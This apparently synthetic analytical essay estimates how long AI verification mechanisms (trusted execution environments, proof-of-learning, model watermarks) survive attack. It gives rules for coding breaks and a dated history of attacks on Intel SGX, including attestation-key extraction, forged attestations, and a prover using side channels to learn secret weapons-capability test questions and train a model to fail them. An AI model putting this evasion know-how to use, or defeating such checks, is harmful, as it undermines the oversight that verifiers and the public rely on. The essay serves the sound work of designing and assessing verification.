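# How quickly new security and AI verification schemes have been broken, and what that implies for untested ones

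## The mechanisms and why their survival time matters

An AI verification mechanism lets one party check whether another is following an agreed rule about training or using AI. The party that must show it followed the rule is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. For example, a company might be the prover and a regulator the verifier. Between states, each government is usually both prover and verifier, since each wants to check the other.

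Most of these mechanisms are new, and hardly anyone has tried to defeat them. A verifier offered a mechanism that has been neither broken nor seriously attacked must judge how long it is likely to hold, with almost no evidence from the mechanism's own history. There is more evidence about older schemes, and three families go back far enough to study: trusted execution environments, proof-of-learning protocols and model watermarks. Researchers have successfully attacked schemes in all three, although how far that record applies to a new design is debatable.

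Governments have begun to make commitments that would need checking. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents want humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side had explained how this would work. The same month, the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the two countries could and could not verify together.

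### What each mechanism should prove

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to protect a program's code and data even from the machine's operator. Chip makers sell it as "confidential computing", mostly to cloud customers who do not want their provider to see their data. Verification depends on another TEE function, attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which code it is running.

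*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties who distrust each other could use this. Both read and approve a program in advance. Each then supplies its own data, encrypted so that only that program on that hardware can open it. The processor runs the program without showing either party the other's data, and a digital signature ties the result to the approved program. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the chain of trust begins with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At start-up the chip accepts only signed firmware (its built-in control software), and a TEE on the machine's main processor then checks the chip's attestation report.

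All of this depends on the attestation key, the secret that signs the statements. Anyone who extracts it can sign a statement about code that never ran, and the signature will look valid.

For example, suppose a developer may deploy only models that have passed a test for weapons-related knowledge. A dishonest developer could submit one model that passes and deploy another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using TEEs to show that the code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) under test match those in deployment. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted part of this by running confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

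Proof-of-learning (PoL) relies on records of the training. Training adjusts a model's weights over many small steps, each using a batch of data. In the original scheme by Jia and colleagues, as Ansari describes it, the prover keeps a log of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints, and the data used between them. The verifier picks some stretches of the log, repeats the steps from a checkpoint with the same data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The scheme is meant to be secure because inventing a log that passes should take at least as much work as doing the training. A false proof that passes with less work is called a spoof.

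Yonadav Shavit later adapted the idea for regulators. In Shavit's version, firmware on the chip periodically saves the weights and computes a hash, a short digest that would change if the weights were altered. Inspectors take a sample of chips and compare their logs with the declared training run. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing anything else, would be too slow at this scale, so Shavit proposed running the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

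Suppose a treaty bans training on certain biological sequence data. A developer declares a training run and hands over its log and data inside the neutral cluster. The verifier re-runs random stretches of the run to check that the declared data produced the declared model, then searches that data for banned sequences. The verifier cannot tell from the log whether the developer did other training on the side. Baker and colleagues therefore pair re-execution with power meters and other sensors, so that the verifier can compare the declared work with the total work the chips did.

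A model watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately places in a model so that somebody can later show where the model came from. One common design trains the model to give odd, pre-chosen answers to a secret list of inputs. Another writes a pattern into the weights that only the holder of a key can read. (Watermarks in the text or images that a model produces are a separate technology. So are model fingerprints, which are identifying traits that a model has anyway, without anybody having put them there.)

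A deployment rule in an agreement might require developers to register powerful models and attach conditions to their use, with each registered model carrying a mark. When an unknown company opens a new AI service, the verifier would send it the secret inputs. If the odd answers come back, the service is probably running a copy of a registered model and the conditions apply. For this to work, the mark has to survive retraining by someone trying to remove it, and nobody should be able to make an unrelated model appear to carry it.

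### Their place in proposed agreements

Two of these families are well established in the policy literature. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four proposals include verification features on the AI chip, the category TEEs belong to. Four include cryptographic proof of training, three include re-running declared workloads, and five include at least one of these two methods. Seven include on-site inspectors, who need no new technology.

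Watermarks appear in none of their categories, nor among the forty entries in Ansari's two surveys of governance mechanisms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes closest. It discusses a registry that would record an identifier for each model, together with hardware that attests which model a chip has loaded. The case for studying watermarks is that, like treaty mechanisms, they are meant to provide evidence that a determined opponent would like to strip or fake.

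Confidential computing is a commercial product, and Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced versions. Yet *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a hardware survey, found that none of the APIs through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon sell access to models offers attested use of a model. The survey rates that application "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years of integration work. It rates both proof-of-learning and attestation strong enough to govern AI chips under a treaty as "requires R&D", a class for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

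Newer proposals are at an even earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a gateway device that would tap an AI cluster's network traffic so that a verifier could later compare it with the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports laboratory measurements of the electric current an Nvidia H200 draws while running different kinds of work.

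Harack and colleagues judge that the parties to an agreement regulating data-centre computation could not verify it if it took effect today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the ability to verify agreements on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years. The November understanding between Trump and Xi is close to this second kind of agreement.

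None of these ratings measures how well a mechanism stands up to attack, though they are easy to misread that way. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's *Beyond Training* already have commercial technology behind them. But none rates as adequate against a highly capable state that is running the model, which is the opponent a treaty verifier must worry about most.

### Base rate, survival time, hazard and censoring

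Estimating how long a mechanism will last requires four terms from statistics, which can be explained with an example about stolen bicycles. Suppose ten people each park a new bicycle in the same yard on 1 January. By the end of the year, thieves have taken four of the bicycles, after two, three, seven and ten months.

The base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a comparable group, which here is four of the ten bicycles stolen within a year. A bicycle's survival time runs from the day its owner first parked it to the day it was stolen. The hazard is the monthly rate of theft among the bicycles still there. The six bicycles that remain on New Year's Eve are censored observations, because we know only that each lasted at least twelve months.

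Accounting for censoring changes the answer a lot. The four stolen bicycles lasted 5.5 months on average. But the whole yard saw four thefts in 94 bicycle-months of parking (22 for the stolen bicycles and 72 for the rest), which is one theft per 23.5 bicycle-months, or a hazard of a little over 4 per cent a month. If that rate stayed constant, a new bicycle would last almost two years on average. Looking only at the stolen bicycles therefore makes the yard seem about four times as dangerous as it is. Anyone who collects famous broken security schemes and leaves out the unbroken ones makes the same mistake.

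It is also possible to make the opposite mistake. Suppose one of the six survivors spent the whole year in a locked cellar that no thief ever entered. We would learn almost nothing about its lock from those twelve months. Much the same is true of a verification mechanism that nobody has attacked, however long ago it was published.

### Why a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" is too little

Two groups have considered much the same chips and reached different views. Harack and colleagues think a rapid rollout may be possible because some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, though they list its resistance to extremely sophisticated attacks as an open research question. Baker and colleagues think the relevant features in the current and next generation of chips are unlikely to be robust. A negotiator would find even a rough estimate of how many years the features would withstand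 attack more useful than either view, because it could be compared with how long the agreement should run and how long a replacement would take.

Arms control agreements can run for a long time. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, provided for thirteen years of on-site inspections. If a mechanism had a constant 10 per cent chance of being broken each year (a figure invented for illustration), it would have a nine-in-ten chance of surviving its first year, and people might well call it "secure". Its chance of surviving all thirteen years would be about one in four.

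A mechanism built into the chip is slow to replace. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. At the same illustrative hazard of 10 per cent a year, the feature has about a one in three chance of being broken during the four-year rollout alone.

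The manufacturer usually can't repair such a flaw either. An update can fix some firmware faults, but hardware faults typically remain until the owner replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Replacing all of them at the same price per chip would cost about $600 billion. This is a rough figure, because the chips differ in price and a real programme would probably exempt some of them.

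Harack and colleagues think that, with focused effort, some devices outside the chip might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months. If a verifier can swap out a network tap in six months, a survival time of two years could be tolerable, but the same survival time could be ruinous for a chip feature that takes six years to replace.

A failure partway through an agreement also does damage. If someone extracts an attestation key in year six, every statement signed with it from then on is worthless as evidence. The verifier may not know when the key was extracted, because a prover who has found a way to cheat has every reason to hide it.

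How much one broken mechanism matters depends on which others are in place. Baker and colleagues divide verification into separate checks, such as confirming that declared work is what the prover says it is and that no undeclared work is going on. A cheat needs to get past only one check, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest. They recommend covering each check with several largely independent mechanisms, so that the regime still works if one fails. This helps less if the mechanisms share a weakness, such as relying on keys from the same supplier.

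Koopmanschap and Barten point to a cruder fallback. If all the chips are in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power, and shutdown stays reliable even when more sophisticated monitoring has failed. That weakens the argument that everything depends on survival time. But a shutdown also stops all the permitted work, and much of the appeal of technical verification is that this work could continue. States that expect to resort to a shutdown every few years may not sign an agreement at all.

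Long lead times also affect when work on a successor has to begin. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that research on hardware mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive", because changes to AI hardware take so long to reach commercial production. If a replacement takes up to eight years and the current mechanism will probably last five, work on the replacement may have to begin as much as three years before the agreement takes effect.

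## Deciding what counts as a break and when the clock starts

An estimate that a mechanism will last five years is of little use until everyone agrees on what starts and ends the five years. Someone who wants security schemes to look fragile can start the clock when a product ships and stop it at the first paper that finds any weakness. A vendor can make them look durable by starting at the first announcement and ignoring every attack that requires soldering. Both can do this without misreporting any case, so we have to set the rules before counting cases.

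*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) is the best model for this kind of count. It examines how many of the encryption and signature schemes submitted to NIST, the US standards agency, as able to withstand quantum computers had since failed. Bernstein included all 69 complete submissions that NIST had posted in 2017, to limit p-hacking, which means trying many ways of counting and publishing the one with the most striking result. No standards body has drawn up a similar list for trusted execution environments, proof-of-learning or model watermarks, so anyone counting breaks in those fields has to rely more on their own judgement.

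### What to count

The unit counted could be a published paper, a product generation or a whole family of schemes. Counting families would give three cases, all broken, and no way to calculate a rate.

Counting smaller units gives more data, but the cases are less independent. Four of Bernstein's 69 schemes rested on closely related mathematics, and a single paper reported attacks on all four. One attack on the merged successor of two other schemes broke both, so two discoveries account for six breaks in the tally. Bernstein warns that his paper's statistics treat the schemes as independent when they plainly are not.

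Ordinary software shows the same problem. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) followed 700 released versions of 38 popular programs and timed how long each went before someone publicly reported an exploitable flaw. The median was 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years. If they had started one clock per program, they would have had 38 observations and presumably much longer times for the later versions. They also found that versions that reused old code tended to have their first flaw reported sooner.

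For TEEs, the most workable unit to count is a product generation, meaning all the chips that share one security design. In October 2015 Intel assigned new part numbers to 21 processor models so that customers could use Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's TEE (*Product Change Notification*, 2015). The silicon was otherwise the same, so counting by part number would have turned one design into 21 cases. For proof-of-learning and watermarks, the unit is the scheme as its designers first published it. This choice has a drawback, because schemes that nobody attacks are counted as long survivors.

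### When to start

SGX also shows how much the start date matters. At a conference on 17–21 May 2015, Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015) presented *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, which showed that a hostile operating system could work out what a protected program was reading by watching which blocks of memory it used. Intel's notice gave 26 October as the expected date of the first SGX-enabled chips. The time to break is therefore about minus five months if the clock starts at first shipment, but positive if it starts when Intel published the design description that Xu and colleagues worked from.

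Counting from wide deployment instead of first shipment can change a scheme's measured survival time by years. Suppose an on-chip mechanism takes four years to become widespread, as in the estimate Ansari cites, and researchers break it three years after the first chip ships. It lasted 36 months from first shipment, but the break came a year before a count from wide deployment would begin.

Clark and colleagues measured the time from public release to the first day on which a recognised source made the flaw freely known. In 62 per cent of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, although they had expected flaws to come fastest at the start, when the easy ones were still there to find. They attribute this to the time attackers need to become familiar with a system. If that is right, the early months of any such measurement partly reflect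 how long people take to learn the system, and an obscure verification device could go a long time without a reported flaw even if it is insecure.

For published schemes, the clock starts on the day the first full version became public, usually as a preprint. For products, it starts at first shipment. If a break came before the start date, the coder records a survival time of zero and notes how early the break was. The coder also records the other possible start dates so that anyone who prefers them can recalculate the survival time. Survival times for the two kinds of scheme are not directly comparable, because counting from a preprint includes the months before most people have heard of the idea, while counting from shipment leaves out the time researchers spent studying the documentation beforehand. A proof-of-learning protocol that lasted 20 months has therefore not necessarily done better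 than a chip that lasted 15.

### Four grades of break

"Broken" covers everything from a worrying result in a simulator to a forged certificate, so each case needs a separate date for each of four grades:

1. Researchers show a weakness in a simplified setting, such as a simulator, a prototype or a very small model.
2. An attacker defeats a security claim within the scheme's stated threat model. The word "break" on its own means this grade.
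3. An attacker defeats the scheme by means that the threat model excludes but that a state could use.
4. An attacker produces false evidence that the verifier accepts.

The 2015 attack is grade one for SGX because Xu and colleagues tested it on a prototype of Haven, a system designed to run ordinary programs inside SGX, using a processor without SGX. They also attacked InkTag, which does a similar job using software alone, and in that case they had a working prototype of the actual system. The same paper can therefore get different grades depending on which scheme the coder is grading.

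Grade three exists because chip makers usually leave physical attacks out of their threat models, but under a treaty the prover has the chips in its own buildings. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced groups and states. Firms would mostly tamper with software. Well-resourced groups could measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage with tools that anyone can buy, and states have laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire it. A coder can assume that a state can carry out any attack a university team demonstrates. But a state that finds a better attack is unlikely to publish it, so grade-three dates are later than the true ones, perhaps much later.

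The first three grades describe the conditions of an attack and the fourth describes its result, so one attack can have two grades. A spoof of proof-of-learning that stays within the threat model is both grade two and grade four. Extracting an attestation key with laboratory equipment and then signing false statements with it is both grade three and grade four.

For a treaty, grade four matters most. An attack that exposes the prover's data harms the prover, but the verifier still learns the truth about what the chips are doing. Forged evidence makes a violation look like compliance, so the verifier has no reason to investigate. This is true whether or not the manufacturer had excluded the method. Baker and colleagues' standard for international verification is that it must work even when a state is determined to hide what it is doing, and such a state will not keep to the manufacturer's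 assumptions.

Grade four requires that the verifier would actually accept the evidence. Ansari argues that treaty hardware could be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, like the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. A forgery that depends on drilling into a chip may therefore stay at grade three if inspectors examine the chips. Ansari also doubts that even a state could physically modify thousands of chips one at a time. This is less reassuring for attestation keys, because an attacker might use a single stolen key to fake attestations for many machines unless the verifier can tie each key to a particular chip.

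The other grades still belong in the record. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically found it politically crucial for verification not to leak secrets that endanger their security, so states could abandon a mechanism that leaks even if its evidence is still sound. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if states think subversion of chip monitoring is sufficiently likely, mutual verification may fail whether or not anyone has cheated. They might then demand to see every workload, or fall back on a shutdown. A convincing grade-three demonstration could cause this failure even if nobody had forged a statement.

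### Bernstein's rules, and what to borrow

NIST's call for submissions required that breaking a scheme take at least as much computation as finding a key of AES-128, a widely used cipher, by search. NIST put that at about 2^143 elementary operations. Bernstein counts a scheme as broken if published research shows that an attacker can defeat its promised security property with less computation. He applies this test to the smallest setting the designers offered in the original 2017 version, and he ignores mistakes in the software. If the research leaves it unclear whether an attack falls below the threshold, he counts the scheme as unbroken.

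The same test covers attacks that rarely succeed, because Bernstein divides the number of operations by the chance of success. One attack on the scheme LEDAcrypt needed about 2^49 operations but recovered only one key in 2^48. That comes to about 2^97 operations per recovered key, still far below the threshold.

A public target stops the coder from moving the threshold after seeing the attack, but it hides some failures. Researchers disproved the claim that FrodoKEM has a large safety margin, but FrodoKEM still counts as unbroken because they did not get the work needed to attack it below that for AES-128. A fixed target also produces close calls, such as EMBLEM. It counts as broken because even the high estimate of the work needed to attack it, 2^136, is below the threshold, but Bernstein concedes that a more precise calculation might reverse the verdict.

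Verification schemes have no shared number like 2^143, but each family has a natural substitute. For proof-of-learning, it is the resources that honest training takes, and for a TEE, it is the maker's threat model on the start date. Removing a watermark should count as a break only if it takes fewer resources than training an equally good model without one, since otherwise the attacker gains nothing by stealing the original. Under this rule, a scheme is harder to break if its maker's promise is vague, which favors makers who promise little.

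**Disputed breaks.** The 2015 attack may not have defeated anything Intel had promised. According to *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016), Intel said it aimed to protect against leaks at a much finer scale than whole blocks of memory, so the leak in this attack may not have been its main concern. Xu and colleagues themselves thought SGX's protections looked adequate for the small, security-minded programs it was designed for, and that the problem came from running ordinary software inside it unchanged. Researchers have also disputed the first published spoof of proof-of-learning.

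Following Bernstein, we count a disputed case as unbroken until an independent team reproduces the attack or the designers concede. We then date the break to the original attack. Counting unresolved disputes as unbroken makes survival times look longer, especially for recent schemes, whose disputes have had less time to settle. We also give a second count that treats every disputed case as broken, to show how much the results depend on this rule.

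When designers patch a broken scheme, the original version still counts as broken and keeps its date, and the repaired version starts a new row with a new clock. Bernstein did this with the signature scheme Picnic, counting the 2017 version as broken and treating the revised version that NIST took forward as a new scheme. The drawback is that a design whose makers repeatedly repair it can add several short-lived entries and look worse than one whose makers gave up.

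The row should also record how long the repair took to reach users. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in cryptographic software, treats a flaw as exploitable from the release of the faulty code until the user installs the fix. The study could only measure up to the release of the fix, so its figures are minimums. The delay in installing fixes could be longer under a treaty, because a prover who wants to cheat has a reason to keep running the faulty version. The verifier would need some way to reject evidence from that version.

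Many schemes have adjustable settings. A proof-of-learning verifier can re-run more or fewer training steps, and a watermark can use a longer or shorter list of secret inputs. The rule is to judge each scheme by the weakest setting its designers recommend for real use, excluding toy examples, and to note whether the strongest setting was also broken. This shortens survival times, since weak settings are usually broken first, and it understates the security available to a verifier who would always choose the strongest. But if schemes were judged by their strongest setting, designers could avoid ever having a scheme counted as broken by adding a setting too slow for anyone to use.

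All of these rules rely on public attacks, which biases the measured failure rates downward. Bernstein calls the results "currently-known-failure rates" and repeatedly cautions that the true rates could be much higher.

People can make mistakes even when the rules are clear. When Bernstein compared the first-round results with someone else's list of attacks on the same 69 schemes, the two differed on 14 of them. Some differences came from scope, such as whether to count attacks on faulty software, and Bernstein attributed the rest to mistakes in the other list or its sources. Bernstein had also co-written the attack on one of the 14. Bernstein's paper gives the number of schemes broken in the first round as 20 in one place and 21 in another. For TEEs and watermarks, where the claims are vaguer, two people should code each case separately and compare their answers before anyone calculates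 a rate.

### The coding sheet

Bernstein kept one line per scheme in a single data file and used a script to generate the tables from it, so that readers could check any entry. The sheet below needs more fields because there are four grades and the start date can be disputed. The first two columns are the blank form, and the third shows the entries for Marlin, an invented chip feature.

| Field | What to enter | Invented case |
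|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Name, version and unit | Marlin, attestation on one generation of AI chip |
| Claim | Promise and threat model on the start date | Someone who controls all the machine's software cannot forge a statement about which code is running. Excludes physical attacks |
| Start date | Date used, then the alternatives | First shipment, March 2022. Design published March 2021; wide deployment March 2025 |
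| Grade one | Date and setting, or "none" | September 2021, in a simulator |
| Grade two | Date and claim defeated, or "none" | None |
| Grade three | Date and excluded method, or "none" | September 2025: laboratory equipment reads protected data |
| Grade four | Date and evidence forged, or "none" | March 2026: same equipment extracts the attestation key, and the verifier accepts false statements |
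| Attacker's access | What the attacker needs, and any traces left | Two days alone with the machine; no visible damage |
| Cost | Cost per attempt divided by chance of success | $4,000 per attempt, works half the time: $8,000 per key |
| Repair | Fix, date available, date installed | None for existing chips. The next generation gets a new row |
| Disputes | Who objects, and on what grounds | None |
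| Last checked | Date of the latest search for attacks | December 2026 |

At grade two, Marlin's survival time is censored at 57 months, and its maker could truthfully say that nobody has broken it within its threat model. At grade four, it failed 48 months after first shipment, 60 months after its design was published, and 12 months after wide deployment, which is probably when a treaty would have begun to rely on it.

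## The attack record of Intel SGX

Intel announced the first SGX shipment for October 2015, so SGX now has eleven years of public record, enough to fill in most of the coding sheet. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (Nilsson, Nikbakht Bideh and Brorsson, 2020) listed 24 attacks, and more have followed. To work out how long SGX lasted, we need to know which protection failed and when. The number of attacks isn't enough, because most of the 24 exposed something much less valuable than an attestation key.

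### What Intel promised in 2015

An SGX program puts its sensitive code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading. The processor also encrypts enclave data before sending it to main memory, so someone who taps that memory should see only ciphertext. But the data is unencrypted inside the processor, where the enclave shares caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and other hardware with the rest of the machine's software. Most attacks on SGX exploit that sharing.

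For attestation, Intel fuses a unique secret into each processor at the factory. The processor uses this secret to prove to Intel that it is genuine, and Intel then certifies an attestation key for the machine. An enclave written by Intel, called the quoting enclave, holds that key. When a program needs to show a remote party which code it is running, the processor computes a digest of the contents of the program's enclave, and the quoting enclave signs it. Because the attestation key is also held in an enclave, anyone who can read any enclave on the machine can probably read the key too.

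According to slides dated June 2015 (Intel, 2015), SGX should keep enclave code and data secret and detect tampering even when a software attacker controls the operating system, reads and writes all visible memory, and chooses which of Intel's patches to install. A prover running its own machines has all of these powers. Intel set a more ambitious goal for attestation, which was that forging a statement should be computationally infeasible even for a "skilled hardware attacker".

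Intel also said that SGX would not stop an attacker who uses side channels, which are ways of working out a secret from the side effects of a computation. It listed power use, cache misses, the timing of branches in the code, and the pages (fixed-size blocks) of memory that a program touches. Because Intel excluded these from the start, a side-channel attack on a shipped SGX chip is grade three under the coding rules.

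### The attacks and their dates

In the table, months run from October 2015 to the month each attack first became public. "Operating system" in the access column means the attacker must control the operating system.

| Attack | Public | Months | Weakness | What attackers obtained | Access needed | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled channel | May 2015 | −5 | Operating system sees which memory pages a program uses | Documents and image outlines, on a prototype | Operating system | Prototype tool to help developers find exposed code |
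| Branch shadowing | Nov 2016 | 13 | Enclave shares the branch predictor | Path taken through the enclave's code | Operating system | No chip fix; developers must change their code |
| First cache attacks | Feb 2017 | 16 | Enclave shares the cache | Encryption keys | Code on the same machine; operating system in some versions | No chip fix; developers must change their code |
| SgxPectre | Feb 2018 | 28 | Outside code steers the processor's guesses | Enclave secrets, including attestation keys | Operating system | Microcode patch and developer guidance |
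| Foreshadow | Aug 2018 | 34 | Processor briefly uses forbidden data from its cache | All enclave memory, attestation keys, forged attestations | Code on the same machine; more reliable with the operating system | Microcode and software patches |
| Plundervolt | Dec 2019 | 50 | Low voltage causes calculation errors | Complete encryption keys | Operating system | Patch disabling the voltage control |
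| Load Value Injection (LVI) | Mar 2020 | 53 | Processor briefly computes with data the attacker planted | Enclave secrets | Operating system | Compiler changes; developers must rebuild enclaves |
| SGAxe | Jun 2020 | 56 | Internal buffers leak data | Attestation key of a fully updated machine | Code on the same machine | Microcode patch, still pending at publication |
| SmashEx | Oct 2021 | 72 | Supporting software mishandles interruptions | Enclave memory and control of its execution | Operating system | New version of the developer kit |
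| ÆPIC Leak | Aug 2022 | 82 | Interrupt controller returns leftover data | Encryption and attestation keys | Administrator rights | Microcode patch |
| Downfall | Aug 2023 | 94 | Vector registers leak leftover data | Data from other programs, including enclaves | Code on the same core | Microcode patch |
| Root-key extraction | Aug 2024 | 106 | Microcode fails to clear secrets | Two root keys of an old processor | Physical access to an unpatched machine | Public statement |

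The early attacks only observed enclaves from outside. Suppose a program calls one function to greet men and another to greet women, and the two sit on different memory pages. An operating system that blocks both pages can learn the user's sex from which page the program tries to access. Xu and colleagues used this technique to recover whole text documents from a single run on the prototype mentioned earlier. A year and a half later, *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside SGX Enclaves with Branch Shadowing* described a similar attack that worked on real SGX hardware and revealed finer detail. Processors store the outcomes of recent branches in the code to predict the next ones, and an attacker can use those records to follow an enclave's path through its code.

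In February 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology showed that a malicious enclave could steal an RSA key, used for encryption and signatures, from another enclave on the same machine within five minutes. *SGX-Timing* describes another early cache attack, which recovered an AES key in under 10 seconds after observing 480 encrypted blocks on average. It targeted AES code from an old version of the OpenSSL library that was already known to leak through the cache, so a careful developer could have avoided this attack.

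**Speculative execution.** To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can measure. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks made this weakness widely known in January 2018. SgxPectre applied Spectre to enclaves and, according to Nilsson and colleagues, extracted attestation keys from Intel's own quoting enclave. The attack works only if the enclave's code contains certain vulnerable patterns.

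In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues read enclave memory even when the enclave's code had no flaws and the enclave was not running. They extracted attestation keys and used them to convince a remote party that code they controlled outside SGX was running in a genuine enclave. Ordinary system logs would not have recorded the attack.

Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that the keys they extracted affected millions of devices. The damage spread beyond the machine they attacked because Intel had designed SGX attestation to protect users' privacy. A signed statement shows that some genuine SGX machine produced it, without revealing which one. A treaty verifier instead needs a key tied to one chip.

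Foreshadow also shows the limits of a formal proof. Intel's engineers had written a mathematical model of the SGX instructions and used automated tools to check, among other things, that any read of an enclave from outside returns dummy data. Intel credited this work with finding "critical architecture bugs" early in the design. But Foreshadow made an earlier permission check fail, so the dummy-data rule never applied, and speculative execution exposed the enclave's real data. The model covered instructions, memory and threads, but apparently not speculative execution. A new verification mechanism may well come with its own proof, and the first thing to check would be what the proof's model leaves out.

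The Plundervolt attack used a control that lets system software adjust the processor's voltage. An attacker who briefly lowers the voltage at the right moment can make an enclave's calculation go wrong, then reconstruct the key from the wrong answers. Intel's patch disabled the control, but attackers can still reach the voltage regulator by other routes. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* cites later hardware-level fault attacks. One of them, VoltPillager, needs about $30 of electronics attached to the motherboard.

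In response to VoltPillager, Intel said that attacks that involve opening the case are outside SGX's threat model. That is hard to reconcile with the goals in the 2015 slides, which explicitly mention skilled hardware attackers. Whether such attacks count has mattered more since 2025, when WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacked SGX through the memory bus. A hardware attack that forges attestation is grade four in any case, and a coder would also count it as grade two under the 2015 slides or grade three under Intel's later statements.

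New attacks on SGX continue to appear. The Estonian technology company Cybernetica maintains a list, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025), and added new SGX attacks in each of the January 2023, January 2024 and February 2025 revisions. The February 2025 revision added SIGY, in which a hostile operating system sends an enclave false signals.

### How long each protection lasted

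These are our calculations for the original 2015 design, from the dates above.

| First public instance | Date | Months from first shipment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak on a prototype | May 2015 | 0 (five months early) | One |
| Leak on shipped chips | Nov 2016 | 13 | Three |
| Encryption key recovered | Feb 2017 | 16 | Three |
| Attestation key extracted | Feb–Aug 2018 | 28–34 | Two |
| Forged attestation accepted | Aug 2018 | 34 | Four |

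Intel had described SGX publicly by September 2013. Counting from that month instead adds 25 months to every figure, which puts the prototype leak at month 20 and the forged attestation at almost five years.

Two of the entries are debatable. Branch shadowing can expose a key if the encryption code branches on the key's bits, so one could date the first key recovery to month 13. The attestation key entry is a range because the first SgxPectre preprint appeared in February 2018 but was later revised, and Foreshadow's date is safer for a complete extraction.

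We think Foreshadow belongs in grade two, although Intel describes it as a speculative-execution side channel and had excluded side channels. The 2015 exclusion was about attackers who gather statistics and draw inferences from them, whereas Foreshadow read the memory itself. Intel also patched the processor, when it could have pointed to the exclusion and left the problem to developers. One reason to prefer the grade-four date is that it does not depend on how Foreshadow is graded.

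The 34 months are an upper limit on how long attestation was safe. A team at KU Leuven reported Foreshadow to Intel on 3 January 2018, in month 27, and a second team independently reported the same flaw on 23 January. People outside Intel therefore knew how to forge attestations more than seven months before the public did. Two academic groups found the flaw within weeks of each other, so a state laboratory could plausibly have found it around then too.

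Because each repair starts a new row, the version of SGX that Intel patched after Foreshadow is timed separately. It lasted at most 22 months, until SGAxe extracted an attestation key again in June 2020.

ÆPIC Leak has a separate row because it affected newer processors, not the 2015 design. In 2021, Intel dropped SGX from its new desktop chips but kept it in servers. The Ice Lake server chips launched that April had a reworked version that could protect far more memory. ÆPIC Leak became public 16 months later, so the redesign did not clearly last longer than the original, even though it came after more than five years of published attacks. This is only one comparison, and researchers in 2021 had tools and experience that nobody had in 2015.

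### The case for Intel

The headlines probably make SGX's record look worse than it is. By our count, 15 of the 24 attacks that Nilsson and colleagues list reveal only timing or patterns of access, and Intel had said in advance that SGX would not prevent those. Another eight read the contents of enclave memory, and the last, Plundervolt, corrupts calculations. By June 2020, Intel had patched the processor's microcode (its lowest-level software, which only the manufacturer can change) against seven of these nine attacks and had promised a patch for an eighth.

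For most of the 15, Intel left the problem to developers, who can write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets. This is reasonable to expect for a short encryption routine but much harder for a large program. More fundamentally, *SGX-Timing* objects that excluding side channels removes a good part of what SGX was for. Intel built SGX to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, and that control makes side channels far easier to exploit.

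Whether the exclusion matters under a treaty depends on whose secrets are in the enclave. A prover has little reason to spy on its own data. But the verifier might send in a confidential set of questions to test a model for weapons-related knowledge. If the prover learned the questions through a side channel, it could train the model to fail them, and the test result would be worthless even though the attestation was genuine. For that use, the relevant survival time may be 13 or 16 months rather than 34.

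Intel's best argument is that SGX can recover after it is broken. Attestation includes the processor's security level, so a remote verifier can refuse machines that lack the latest patch. The keys also change with each security update. A patched processor can calculate the older keys, but an attacker who has broken an older version should not be able to calculate the newer ones. Once verifiers stop accepting the old version, keys stolen from it are useless. Training logs and model watermarks have no equivalent way to recover.

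SGX can recover from an attack only after the underlying flaw is patched. SGAxe relied on CacheOut, a flaw that had been public since 27 January 2020. In June, The Hacker News (2020) reported that SGAxe could extract keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation server trusted, and Intel had still not released the microcode fix. For more than four months, even a verifier who required every available update would have accepted forged attestations.

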